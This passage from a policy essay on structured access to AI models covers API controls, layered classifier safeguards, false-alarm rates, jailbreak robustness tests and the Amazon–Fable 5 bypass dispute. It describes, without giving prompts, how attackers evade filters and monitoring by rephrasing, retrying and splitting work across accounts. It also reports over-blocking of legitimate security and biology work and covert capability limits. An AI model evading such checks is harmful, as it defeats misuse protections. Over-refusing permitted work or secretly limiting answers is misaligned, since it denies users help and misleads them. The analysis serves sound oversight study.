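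She wrote that API access suits structured access because the developer can track research and users are unlikely to create a modified version. But a system's level on the gradient does not show whether its developer practises structured access. A company that reviews every application built on its API, as OpenAI did, and one that sells to anybody and keeps no records would both be at the fourth level. Structured access also concerns what the developer does after release, including how it treats different users and whether it can change its mind.

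The gradient's order also doesn't always match how much control the developer keeps. Staged release is next to full secrecy, but people could download the smallest GPT-2 model from the first day. OpenAI had less control over that model than over GPT-3, even though GPT-3 is nearer the open end.

Releasing a model openly does not guarantee that people can use it. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish between making a model available and making it accessible. By their estimate, the graphics chips needed to run Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model cost at least $200,000, while a customer could send a million tokens (word fragments) to OpenAI's GPT-4 for $10. A hosted model with strict conditions may be more useful than a free download to someone who cannot afford the chips.

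Some newer proposals would match the kind of access to the risk. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes that regulators sort models into three tiers. Anyone could download simple models meant for teaching. Research models would require registration and identity checks that tighten as ability rises, and the most capable models would be available only through structured access. Regulators would assign a tier for each of four factors, which are the model's ability, its autonomy, the field it serves, and its purpose and safety record, and then apply the highest. A fairly ordinary model that acts for long periods without supervision could therefore be placed in the top tier.

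Toh and Jain distinguish their scheme from structured access, which they describe as a developer's decision about its own interface. This overstates the difference, since Shevlane also suggested that governments or neutral bodies might decide who gets access. A more serious problem is that Toh and Jain promise monitoring and revocation wherever access is gated, but their middle tier allows either hosting or downloads for registered users. They themselves explain that a developer loses these powers over any downloaded copy, and registering the user does not restore them.

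*Beyond the Binary*, by Özcan and colleagues, would let credentialed researchers download some high-risk models and would offer other people a "sandbox" where they can work with a model without getting its raw weights. Only the sandbox passes the tests of whether a provider can set conditions on use and withdraw access.

### What people may know and what they may do

Structured access is also closely related to, and easily confused with, "structured transparency", the aim of letting people put sensitive information to good use without letting them misuse it. According to *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020), a system achieves this to the extent that it enforces rules, set in advance, about who should know what, when they should know it, and what they should be able to do with the knowledge. In a secret ballot, for example, the public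 learns the totals but not how each person voted.

Trask and colleagues divide the task into five parts, which they illustrate with a letter:

- **Input privacy** lets others process information without seeing it, as an envelope lets the post office carry a letter unread.
- **Output privacy** stops the recipient from working out more than the sender meant to reveal. The writer leaves sensitive details out of the letter.
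- **Input verification** shows where the information came from, like a signature.
- **Output verification** shows that nobody has tampered with it on the way, like a wax seal.
- **Flow governance** settles who can change the arrangement, as when the letter travels in a safe and only the recipient knows the combination.

They also describe three obstacles. The copy problem is that anyone who receives information can generally do what they like with it. The bundling problem is that one fact often comes with others, as when showing a driving licence to prove your age also reveals your address. An overseer could prevent both kinds of misuse, but would then know the most and need to be watched too, which is the recursive oversight problem.

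The copy and bundling problems are severe for model weights. Hosting a model eases both, but it also lets the host read every user's requests, so users have reason to ask who oversees the host. Trask and colleagues hope that cryptography will eventually let companies process data they cannot see, and Shevlane cites their work as a way to monitor users while better respecting their privacy.

Shevlane distinguishes structured transparency, which governs what somebody knows about an AI system, from structured access, which governs what they can do with it. A regulator might read a model's safety tests without being able to use the model, while a schoolchild can use a chatbot without knowing how it works. The distinction is a little blurred because Trask and colleagues' definition of structured transparency also covers what people do with their knowledge. The two ideas also overlap in Shevlane's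 proposals for research access, which would give outsiders findings about a model but not its weights.

### Hosting without opacity, and APIs without control

A company that keeps its model's weights private can still be open about safety. In a letter to Meta, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal complained that the company had published few details about how it tested LLaMA or tried to prevent abuse, and that OpenAI had documented its closed models, ChatGPT and GPT-4, more extensively. Researchers with LLaMA's weights could run their own tests, though, while readers of OpenAI's documents had to take more on trust. To address this, Shevlane proposes that governments require developers to give outside researchers a minimum level of access.

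An API provides structured access only if the company uses it to control how the model is used. A company that answers any request from anybody, without accounts, rules or records, could control use but doesn't. Adding written rules alone would change little, because the company could not tell who was breaking them. Google, by contrast, limits who can use the face recognition feature of its Vision API, and the feature recognises only a particular set of celebrities.

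An API with strict rules can still give the developer little control if the model's weights are also public. Customers could use Llama 3.1 through an API for $5 per million input tokens, according to Solaiman and colleagues, but Meta had also published the weights. A host could ban a customer for abuse, but a customer with enough computing power could download the same model and keep using it.

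## Restricting uses: rules, filters and monitoring

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can set up checks on how people use the model. Shevlane calls use controls "software-level" if they are built into the AI system and "procedural" if they are part of the way people get and keep access. To stop people from using its model for medical diagnosis, for example, a developer could train the model without medical text, a software-level control, or turn away customers who plan to use it for diagnosis, a procedural one.

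According to *Structured access*, OpenAI considered some uses generally safe under its early rules for GPT-3, such as extracting keywords from a passage, and banned others, such as spam. It decided the rest case by case, including requests to use GPT-3 for social media posts.

The chatbot in Shevlane's example, which answers only mathematics questions, depends on both software and procedural controls. The software's template includes sample refusals, but the business running the chatbot could delete them at any time, so OpenAI also needs a procedure for monitoring the prompts and cutting off access.

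### How a service checks a request

OpenAI's safeguards have become much more elaborate since then. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the ones around a family of three models that it released in July. Suppose a user asks Sol, the most capable of the three, to find flaws in a company's server and write an attack that exploits them. OpenAI's usage policies forbid malicious hacking, but a rule alone does not stop anyone. The request then faces several other controls:

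1. Sol may refuse, because OpenAI trained it to decline requests of this kind.
2. If Sol starts to answer, a classifier (an automated system that sorts content into categories) monitors the activity inside Sol's network. Certain patterns suggest that harmful text is coming. The service then pauses the answer while another system checks it.
3. A fast classifier also scans the conversation to see whether it concerns cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. It passes relevant messages to a "safety reasoner", a language model trained to compare answers with a list of threats. The safety reasoner can block the answer.
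4. If the account keeps making such requests, OpenAI may review it, sometimes with a person involved. OpenAI can then monitor the account more closely, tighten its filters, or suspend or ban it.

The account review is a procedural control, but it depends on software to detect suspicious behaviour. A host can also limit how many requests each account can send, which slows down anyone trying one phrasing after another.

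When a request comes through another company's product, OpenAI might see only that company's account. OpenAI therefore lets such companies attach an identifier to each end user's requests, so that it can act against one person without cutting off the product's other users.

OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail on the same request. Anthropic pointed to a similar separation when a researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that the researcher had only coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which is possible with nearly all language models, and that the classifiers still worked.

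### False alarms

When malicious requests are rare, even an accurate filter blocks mostly legitimate ones. A hypothetical service might receive 10 million security-related requests, of which 1 in 10,000 is malicious. If its filter catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, it will block 950 malicious requests and about 100,000 legitimate ones.

| | Malicious requests | Legitimate requests |
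|---|---|---|
| Received | 1,000 | 9,999,000 |
| Blocked | 950 | 99,990 |
| Allowed | 50 | 9,899,010 |

The filter blocks 950 malicious requests and about 100,000 legitimate ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 blocked requests are malicious. A single blocked request is therefore weak evidence against a user, and a company that banned accounts on that basis would mostly ban innocent customers.

A second check can reduce the number of legitimate requests blocked. Suppose a slower, more careful system rechecks everything the filter blocked, and releases 95% of the legitimate requests and 5% of the malicious ones. The service now blocks only about 5,000 legitimate requests, but the number of malicious requests that get through rises from 50 to nearly 100. OpenAI's fast classifier and safety reasoner work in sequence in much the same way.

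An attacker can also rephrase a request and try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting past the first filter, an attacker who made 14 attempts would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since an attacker can learn from each refusal. The possibility of repeated attempts is a good reason to keep records of each account, even when the filter is accurate.

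When Anthropic released Fable 5, it set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless in order to miss fewer harmful ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin". The service passes a blocked request to Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and notifies the user. Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*.

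Blocks are much more common in certain subjects than that average suggests. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports tests by Vals AI, which evaluates models. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the combined score was 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused. The score fell to 56% when Vals AI counted the refusals as failures. The score on Vals AI's overall index hardly changed, so a typical customer might not notice the filter, while a biologist would find it a serious obstacle. Anthropic later narrowed the biology classifier to block far fewer harmless requests, as *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains.

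OpenAI also became more cautious with GPT-5.6. It reported that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and it gave users an easy way to retry a prompt on a less capable model. In biology, however, Sol's trained refusals became less cautious. Sol responded properly to 98.9% of harmless test prompts, up from 91.7% for GPT-5.5, but its rate of safe responses to the most dangerous prompts fell from 95.8% to 94.3%.

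Users can at least work around a block they know about. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the model originally had some hidden limits as well, and that Anthropic withdrew them within about a day of the launch, after AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". When limits are hidden, an attacker learns less about where the boundary is, but an honest user can't tell whether a poor answer is the best the model can do.

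### Why a request may not reveal its purpose

Better classifiers can reduce false alarms, but sometimes nothing in the text of a request distinguishes good uses from bad ones. A security consultant hired by a company to break into its network may send exactly the same request as a criminal.

After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic published the four categories that its cybersecurity classifiers use:

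- **Prohibited use** includes ransomware and sabotage of power or water supplies. These offer attackers far more than they offer defenders.
- **High-risk dual use** includes developing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. Security professionals do this in their daily work, but it looks like an attack because it imitates one.
- **Low-risk dual use** includes finding flaws that other models can already find. It tends to help defenders.
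- **Benign use** includes debugging, installing security updates and responding to a break-in.

Anthropic wants to block prohibited and high-risk requests. It expects to allow many low-risk ones, although its safety margin still blocks a large fraction of them. It says that whether high-risk work is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and with what authorisation. Anthropic cannot verify this from a prompt, because anyone can claim to have permission. Until it can better limit these abilities to people it has reason to trust, Fable 5 is meant to refuse high-risk requests even from legitimate users.

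Bianco (2026) argues in *The safety penalty* that increasingly restrictive models hamper security teams responding to attacks, while attackers face no such constraint. Anthropic classes incident response as benign, so when Fable 5 blocks it, the classifier has made a mistake, but the block still hinders the team's response.

### How well the safeguards hold

The UK government's AI Security Institute said in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. Its experts pose as attackers and try to extract answers that a developer's policies forbid. They count a jailbreak as a success only if it works across many malicious requests and produces answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

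Getting past safeguards became much harder for some models. AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests that could help someone misuse biology. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes with a publicly known technique, and it then complied with 98% of the harmful requests. Breaking the second took more than seven hours and a new technique, which worked on 89% of the requests. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. It also notes that compliance is an imperfect measure of danger, because it does not show whether the answer is correct or whether a novice could follow it.

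Protection varied widely. One model withstood attacks on its biology safeguards for five hours, but an expert needed only 10 minutes to break its safeguards in another area. More capable models were hardly any more robust, and AISI attributed the differences mostly to how much work each developer had put into its defences. Hosting also helped, as AISI's experts needed about 20 minutes to break the safeguards of an open-weight model, compared with five hours for a well-defended closed one.

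Cybersecurity safeguards failed more quickly in the 2026 tests. AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request in the test, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI updated the safeguards, but AISI could not verify the fix.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a chip common in AI data centres. It then tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of tasks involving software flaws. With the blocking systems off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% normally, so the jailbreak had not made it less able. With them on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks at first. It succeeded on none after OpenAI made changes, but that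 result covers only one attack, which OpenAI already knew about.

AISI also tested GPT-5.6 several times and found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. Some of them let the model work through long tasks such as developing exploits. OpenAI worked to fix each jailbreak before launch, but AISI expects further testing to find similar ones. An equally skilled outside attacker would probably need longer, because AISI could see the exact wording of the policies, the safety reasoner's written reasoning and the classifiers' verdicts as they came in.

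OpenAI also measured its filters on a test set it made deliberately difficult. They flagged 94.8% of the high-risk biology examples and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones. The filters may do better on ordinary traffic, but a determined attacker's requests are likely to resemble those in the test set.

Anthropic's own results for Fable 5 were better. The company had an automated attacker try to get the model to complete short hacking tasks over 400 turns of conversation, going back a step whenever a safeguard blocked it. The attacker succeeded 5.4% of the time, compared with 56.6% against Opus 4.8, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. Most of the tasks were simple, such as encrypting files on a remote server, so the test doesn't show how often a real cyberattack would get through.

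Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* said that the company's own teams, the US government, AISI and private organisations had spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak by 12 June. Anthropic still suspected that perfect resistance was "not currently possible for any model provider" and thought someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. It aimed to make universal jailbreaks very expensive to develop, keep other jailbreaks narrow, and use monitoring to shut down attacks that succeeded.

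For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research group FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions to estimate what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000 for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but found that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300.

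FAR.AI's result for Sol does not contradict AISI's, because AISI had inside information and OpenAI had fixed the jailbreaks AISI reported before the launch. The $14,000 cost of an attack would deter most people who are merely curious, but a criminal gang that expects to earn much more from it could easily afford it.

### What Amazon's researchers showed

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small number of approved partners and released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Amazon, which Fortune (2026) described as one of Anthropic's top investors, soon began testing Fable 5, and its researchers used a series of prompts to get information about cyberattacks that the model should have withheld, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* Anthropic's model (Nolan, 2026). Amazon reported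 this to US officials on 11 June, and the government's order cut off access the next day.

The two sides gave very different accounts of the finding. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), sources said Amazon had reached parts of the Mythos model that posed a national security threat. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the company should have paused access or fixed the problem instead of dismissing it as isolated.

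Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. The model had found a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's invitation. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report.

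Anthropic's first statement did not mention that, in one case, Fable 5 had also written code to show how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic disclosed this on 30 June and said that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. It also said that several less capable models could find the same flaws as Fable 5.

Amazon's researchers seem to have found a real gap in the safeguards, since Anthropic itself called the technique a bypass and trained a new classifier to stop it. The evidence that an attacker gained anything from this gap is much weaker. Anthropic's comparisons with other models deserve some caution because it ran them itself, but the government had not published evidence of a more serious ability. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the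 old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic's description of the incident as "routine defensive cybersecurity work" is still a little too generous. Its own categories, published soon afterwards, class exploit development as high-risk dual use, and it says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. A simple exploit that any model can write does no extra harm, but it matters whether the same technique would have produced a more difficult one. Anthropic says the technique did not expose any abilities unique to Mythos.

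The new classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests from other customers during ordinary coding and debugging.

The dispute was harder to settle because the industry had no agreed way to grade a jailbreak. Anthropic has since drafted a scale from 0 to 4 with Amazon and other partners. The score depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could learn of it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 regardless of the other factors. For example, a jailbreak that revealed Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, would have been serious in December 2021 but would score 0 today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

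This is a sensible way to measure immediate harm, and it would give Amazon's finding a very low score if Anthropic's account is accurate. But a jailbreak that yields nothing new can still be an early warning that a safeguard is weak. The draft partly allows for this by letting assessors raise a score, for example when a developer has no quick way to fix the problem.

### Monitoring and privacy

A careful attacker can evade checks on individual requests by dividing a job into harmless-looking pieces and spreading them over several sessions and accounts. The host has to keep records to connect the pieces. Anthropic therefore began requiring 30-day retention of customer data with Fable 5, even for businesses that previously had "zero data retention" agreements. It said the change would help it investigate jailbreaks but had real drawbacks with customers.

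A law firm's prompts may contain privileged material, and a bank's may contain information that could move share prices. Anthropic reports in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that many businesses understood the reason for retention but found it difficult to accept, especially in regulated industries. Some could not let Anthropic's staff review a suspicious conversation because of rules about who may read certain records. Forrester warned businesses that safety monitoring had moved close to "potential government visibility".

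Anthropic announced a compromise around the time it released Fable 5.1, in September 2026. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a business can keep the logs in its own cloud account, protected by its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen passwords. They send any warnings to the customer, whose staff can investigate without anyone at Anthropic having to read the conversations.

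This goes some way towards the privacy-respecting monitoring that Shevlane hoped for, although software still reads everything. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases during the autumn. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention, so Anthropic went without the records of their use that it had called necessary for detecting the most sophisticated misuse.

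Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the new system still lets it police malicious use. The system suits a company whose employee's password has been stolen, because the company wants to catch the thief. It is less clear how well the system would work if the people receiving the warnings were the ones misusing the model.

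## Restricting users: identity checks and tiers of access

Fable 5 refuses to write exploits even for legitimate security professionals, because Anthropic cannot tell from a prompt who is asking. A developer that wants to serve these professionals has to find out who they are.

OpenAI and Anthropic run vetted tiers, which place fewer restrictions on people and organisations they have checked. Some vetted users get the same model as the public with weaker filters. Others get a separate version trained to refuse less.

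### What a check can prove

Suppose a penetration tester, someone organisations pay to attack their systems and report the weaknesses, asks a model to help her break into a hospital's network. Before the model helps, the developer would like to know who she is, who she works for, what she plans to do, and whether the hospital has agreed to it.

An applicant's identity is the easiest thing to check. OpenAI uses a company called Persona to check a government ID and other signals, such as the health of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Anthropic may also ask for a live selfie, according to its *Cyber Verification Program*. If the check works, the developer knows that a real person with that name is behind the account. A criminal with a valid passport would still pass, but the developer could then ban the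 person instead of just an email address, which may deter some people from misusing the model.

To check a tester's affiliation, Anthropic asks for her firm's legal name and registration number. For higher levels of access, the firm can cite a recent credit for discovering a software flaw, or membership of a recognised body of security teams. Anthropic prefers public registries that it can consult itself, and usually won't accept a LinkedIn profile. These checks show that the firm exists and does security work, but not that the tester is honest or is working for the firm when she sends the request.

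To learn an applicant's purpose, the developer relies mostly on what she writes on the application form. Her description becomes more useful later, when the developer can compare it with what she does. The security practitioner Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, likens this to the "know your customer" rules for banks, which establish what a customer's normal activity looks like so that abnormal activity stands out.

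The hospital's authorisation matters most and is the hardest to check. Anthropic requires a company's in-house red team, which practises attacks on the company's own systems, to confirm that someone with authority over those systems approves each test in advance. A small testing firm may have to supply a redacted contract, a test report or a client reference from the past 12 months. These documents show that earlier clients hired the firm, but not that this hospital did. To verify that, the developer would have to contact the hospital before every test.

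The developer therefore learns much more about the user than about any particular use, and still needs filters and monitoring inside the vetted tier.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, alongside the model GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals could verify their identity to get fewer interruptions, and security teams that wanted a more permissive model could express interest in an invitation-only programme (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026).

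In April OpenAI began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned to refuse fewer security requests. OpenAI wrote in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted clear, objective criteria that it could increasingly apply automatically.

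OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) shows how the levels of access differed. In its example, a user asks for a working attack on a known flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 declines and offers to write a scanner that detects the flaw. With trusted access, the same model writes the attack and a vulnerable server to test it on. The user then asks to run the attack against a live website. GPT-5.5 declines even with trusted access, but GPT-5.5-Cyber builds a tool to do it. The example includes no check of who owns the website, so OpenAI was relying on vetting and monitoring its users to keep such attacks legal.

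On 11 May OpenAI announced Daybreak, a wider cyber defence initiative whose launch partners included Cloudflare and Cisco, according to IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race*. Trusted Access for Cyber became part of it, and in August OpenAI split the vetted users into two tiers, Blue and Red. The table lists the rules OpenAI had published by November.

| Level | Who can apply | What it unlocks |
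|---|---|---|
| Standard | No application needed | General models with ordinary safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some general models, up to GPT-6 Sol, for defensive work |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations | GPT-5.6-Cyber, and fewer refusals on general models, including the newest |
| Red with separate approval | Selected Red organisations | GPT-6 Cyber |

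Blue and Red differ greatly on the most sensitive work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test in which the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of requests such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack. Sol with Blue access completed 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Blue removes the filters around Sol, but Sol's training still leads it to refuse. The test left out the everyday defensive work that Blue is for, so it doesn't measure how useful Blue is for that work.

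Red users benefit more from fewer refusals than from greater skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than Sol at turning known flaws into working attacks, but did worse on a test of finding and reporting flaws, partly because its reports were sometimes too short.

Blue has also become less useful as OpenAI has released new models. GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra keep their ordinary safeguards for Blue users, who have to choose between the newest model and a more permissive one. Individuals can apply only for Blue, so an independent researcher generally cannot use the newest model with reduced refusals, whatever their record. OpenAI says it is working to extend Astra's reduced refusals to Blue users. For now, the rules fall well short of its aim in April of serving legitimate defenders "large and small".

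OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November but gave access to only a small number of approved customers because of concern that it could supercharge cyberattacks (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*). Approved organisations can reach it through the API only from internet addresses on an agreed list. OpenAI says in *GPT‑6 Cyber* that it trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. This should help honest testers keep their AI agents out of other people's networks, but it gives little protection against a dishonest tester, who can set a false scope.

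### Hardware keys and failed applications

An individual who wants Blue access needs a paid plan, an identity check and at least one physical security key. The key is a small device that plugs into a computer or taps against a phone and proves to the website that its holder is present. A thief can use a fake website to steal a password, but not to copy the secret stored in the key. OpenAI first gave existing members until 1 September to set up a key, and later moved the deadline to 1 October.

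People who fail the checks can still use OpenAI's ordinary models. In August, OpenAI allowed no retries or appeals after a failed verification, and its support staff could not overturn or explain the result. During the same period, OpenAI discovered a fault in its verification process and removed Blue access from the affected accounts. It apologised and invited people to reapply, but did not promise to restore their access.

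This rule is harsh, given that the process makes mistakes. If malicious applicants are rare, most of the people an imperfect check rejects will be legitimate, just as most of the requests a filter blocks are legitimate. Allowing retries would also give fraudsters another chance, but human review of disputed cases would carry less of that risk.

A refusal can matter a great deal in an emergency. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in 2026, the people responding could not use frontier models, according to Alex Goller of the security company Illumio. Goller said in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* that Blue fixes this gap. It probably does for a team that already has access, but a team that applies during an attack still has to wait for a decision.

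### How Anthropic chose organisations

Anthropic began with a much smaller group. On 7 April 2026 it announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5. The launch partners listed in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* include Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

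In June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations, based in more than 15 countries. They included suppliers of power, water and healthcare, which the first group had mostly lacked. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

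OpenAI checks whether individual applicants seem trustworthy, while Anthropic first looked at how many people depended on an organisation's software. Anthropic's approach makes sense when a model is too risky to share widely, because a fix to a major operating system protects everyone who installs the update. It is also easier to monitor 200 organisations than many thousands of individuals.

The drawback is that outsiders cannot easily judge the choices. Anthropic had not published a full list of partners when Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* appeared in April. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect US critical infrastructure, did not have access then, although the National Security Agency was already using the model.

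In October, Anthropic moved closer to OpenAI's approach by dividing its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers that organisations can apply to join. Glasswing members are moving to the highest tier.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Testing power grids, flight systems or bank transfer networks |
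| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Red Team decisions currently take longer than two weeks because of high demand. Anthropic reviews Specialized applications with the US government. An applicant who fails can reapply after seven days and keeps any lower tier they qualify for. This is fairer than OpenAI's August rule, because a tester with poor paperwork can reapply with better evidence.

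Better evidence will not get some organisations access, because Anthropic also considers the applicant's legal environment and the risk that somebody will divert the model's abilities or compel access to them. An honest hospital could therefore be denied access because of the country it is in. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. OpenAI seems less worried about such customers, since its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) lists defence and law enforcement organisations among those already using Daybreak.

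### The case for differential access

The policy argument behind both programmes predates them. *Asymmetry by Design* (Ee, Covino and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposed "differential access", which means shaping who can use advanced AI hacking abilities so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers.

The IAPS report suggests three approaches for developers. For lower-risk abilities, they should promote access and encourage defenders to adopt the tools. For medium-risk abilities, they should control distribution and give certain defenders priority. For the most dangerous abilities, they should deny access by default but still find a way to let some defenders prepare.

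The last recommendation may be safer than keeping a dangerous model from everybody, because other developers will probably build similar models and attackers will eventually get hold of one. Anthropic predicted in June that many companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. If defenders use that time to find and repair flaws, attackers will find fewer of them. Once a company has repaired a flaw and its customers have installed the update, the protection lasts even after everyone has the model.

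So the size of the benefit depends on whether defenders can finish the repairs before the lead runs out. Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by June, but Anthropic said the bottleneck had become verifying, reporting and repairing them. A web company may be able to update its servers overnight, while a water utility with old equipment and few staff may not finish within a year. A six-month lead would therefore help the web company far more.

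The R Street Institute, a think tank, objects that banks, hospitals and utilities remain vulnerable for longer if they have to wait for the best tools, while attackers keep attacking. This is a strong objection to slow vetting but a weaker one to vetting itself, because immediate public release would give attackers the same tools at the same time.

IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* makes a related criticism of who gets access. It says Glasswing and Trusted Access for Cyber bring broad benefits because so many people use the partners' products, but federal agencies and critical infrastructure operators appeared less involved. It also notes that AI companies choose defenders without the government's classified knowledge of threats. In Lawfare, researchers behind the original report added that neither company had a concrete strategy for using access to improve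 defence at the organisations that need it most.

Both companies have since tried to reach smaller defenders. In September OpenAI committed $1 billion over roughly six months to subsidised access, training and technical help, starting in the United States with recipients such as water systems, electricity grids, local governments and community banks. Funding training addresses the Lawfare criticism more directly than approving more users would. The scheme does less for small organisations outside the United States, although OpenAI intended to extend it to partner countries.

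Another solution is to give defenders the model's results without access to the model itself. In August Anthropic began using Mythos 5 to scan business customers' code. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that customers receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but cannot ask Mythos to write an exploit. Small organisations can benefit without employing anyone who qualifies for a higher tier. The safeguard depends on customers scanning only their own code, since a list of flaws in someone else's software is also useful to an attacker.

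### Stolen logins and dishonest insiders

Vetting makes an approved account more valuable to steal, especially one that can use GPT-5.6-Cyber. Both companies therefore combine identity checks with strict login rules.

Anthropic's rules also cover API keys, the secret codes that programs use in place of a password. A programmer can easily leave one in a shared file. Defense Access users must replace their keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 they may not use long-lived keys. The two higher tiers already require organisations using Anthropic's own API console to turn API keys off.

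None of this stops an approved user from willingly lending an account. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid customers from passing on access without permission, but a security key cannot show whether its owner or someone else is using the laptop. Login rules also don't help when somebody reaches a model without going through the application process, as a Discord group reportedly did with Mythos Preview.

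An insider who has passed every check is even harder to catch. Anthropic requires background checks for its two higher tiers, and limits the number of users partly to keep access within a named team. The users' employer attests that it has carried out the checks, so they are less reliable if the employer is careless or dishonest. A background check also covers only a person's past, so a tester with an excellent record can later take a bribe or attack a former employer out of anger.

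Monitoring is the main protection left. Anthropic's verification programme normally requires data retention, except for customers with an exemption for Fable or Mythos. Access to OpenAI's Daybreak doesn't automatically include zero data retention. A tester's normal work looks so much like an attack that, even with complete records, the developer may not be able to identify an unauthorised attack unless it knows which systems the tester has permission to attack.

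Very little public data exists on how well these restrictions work. OpenAI said in September that thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak, and Anthropic has given approximate numbers for Glasswing. Neither company seems to have published how many people applied, how many it refused, how many refusals were mistakes, or how often approved users misused a model. Without a refusal rate, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI chose the 2,000 carefully or accepted nearly everyone who applied. On misuse, OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says only that the checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

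### Vetted access in biology

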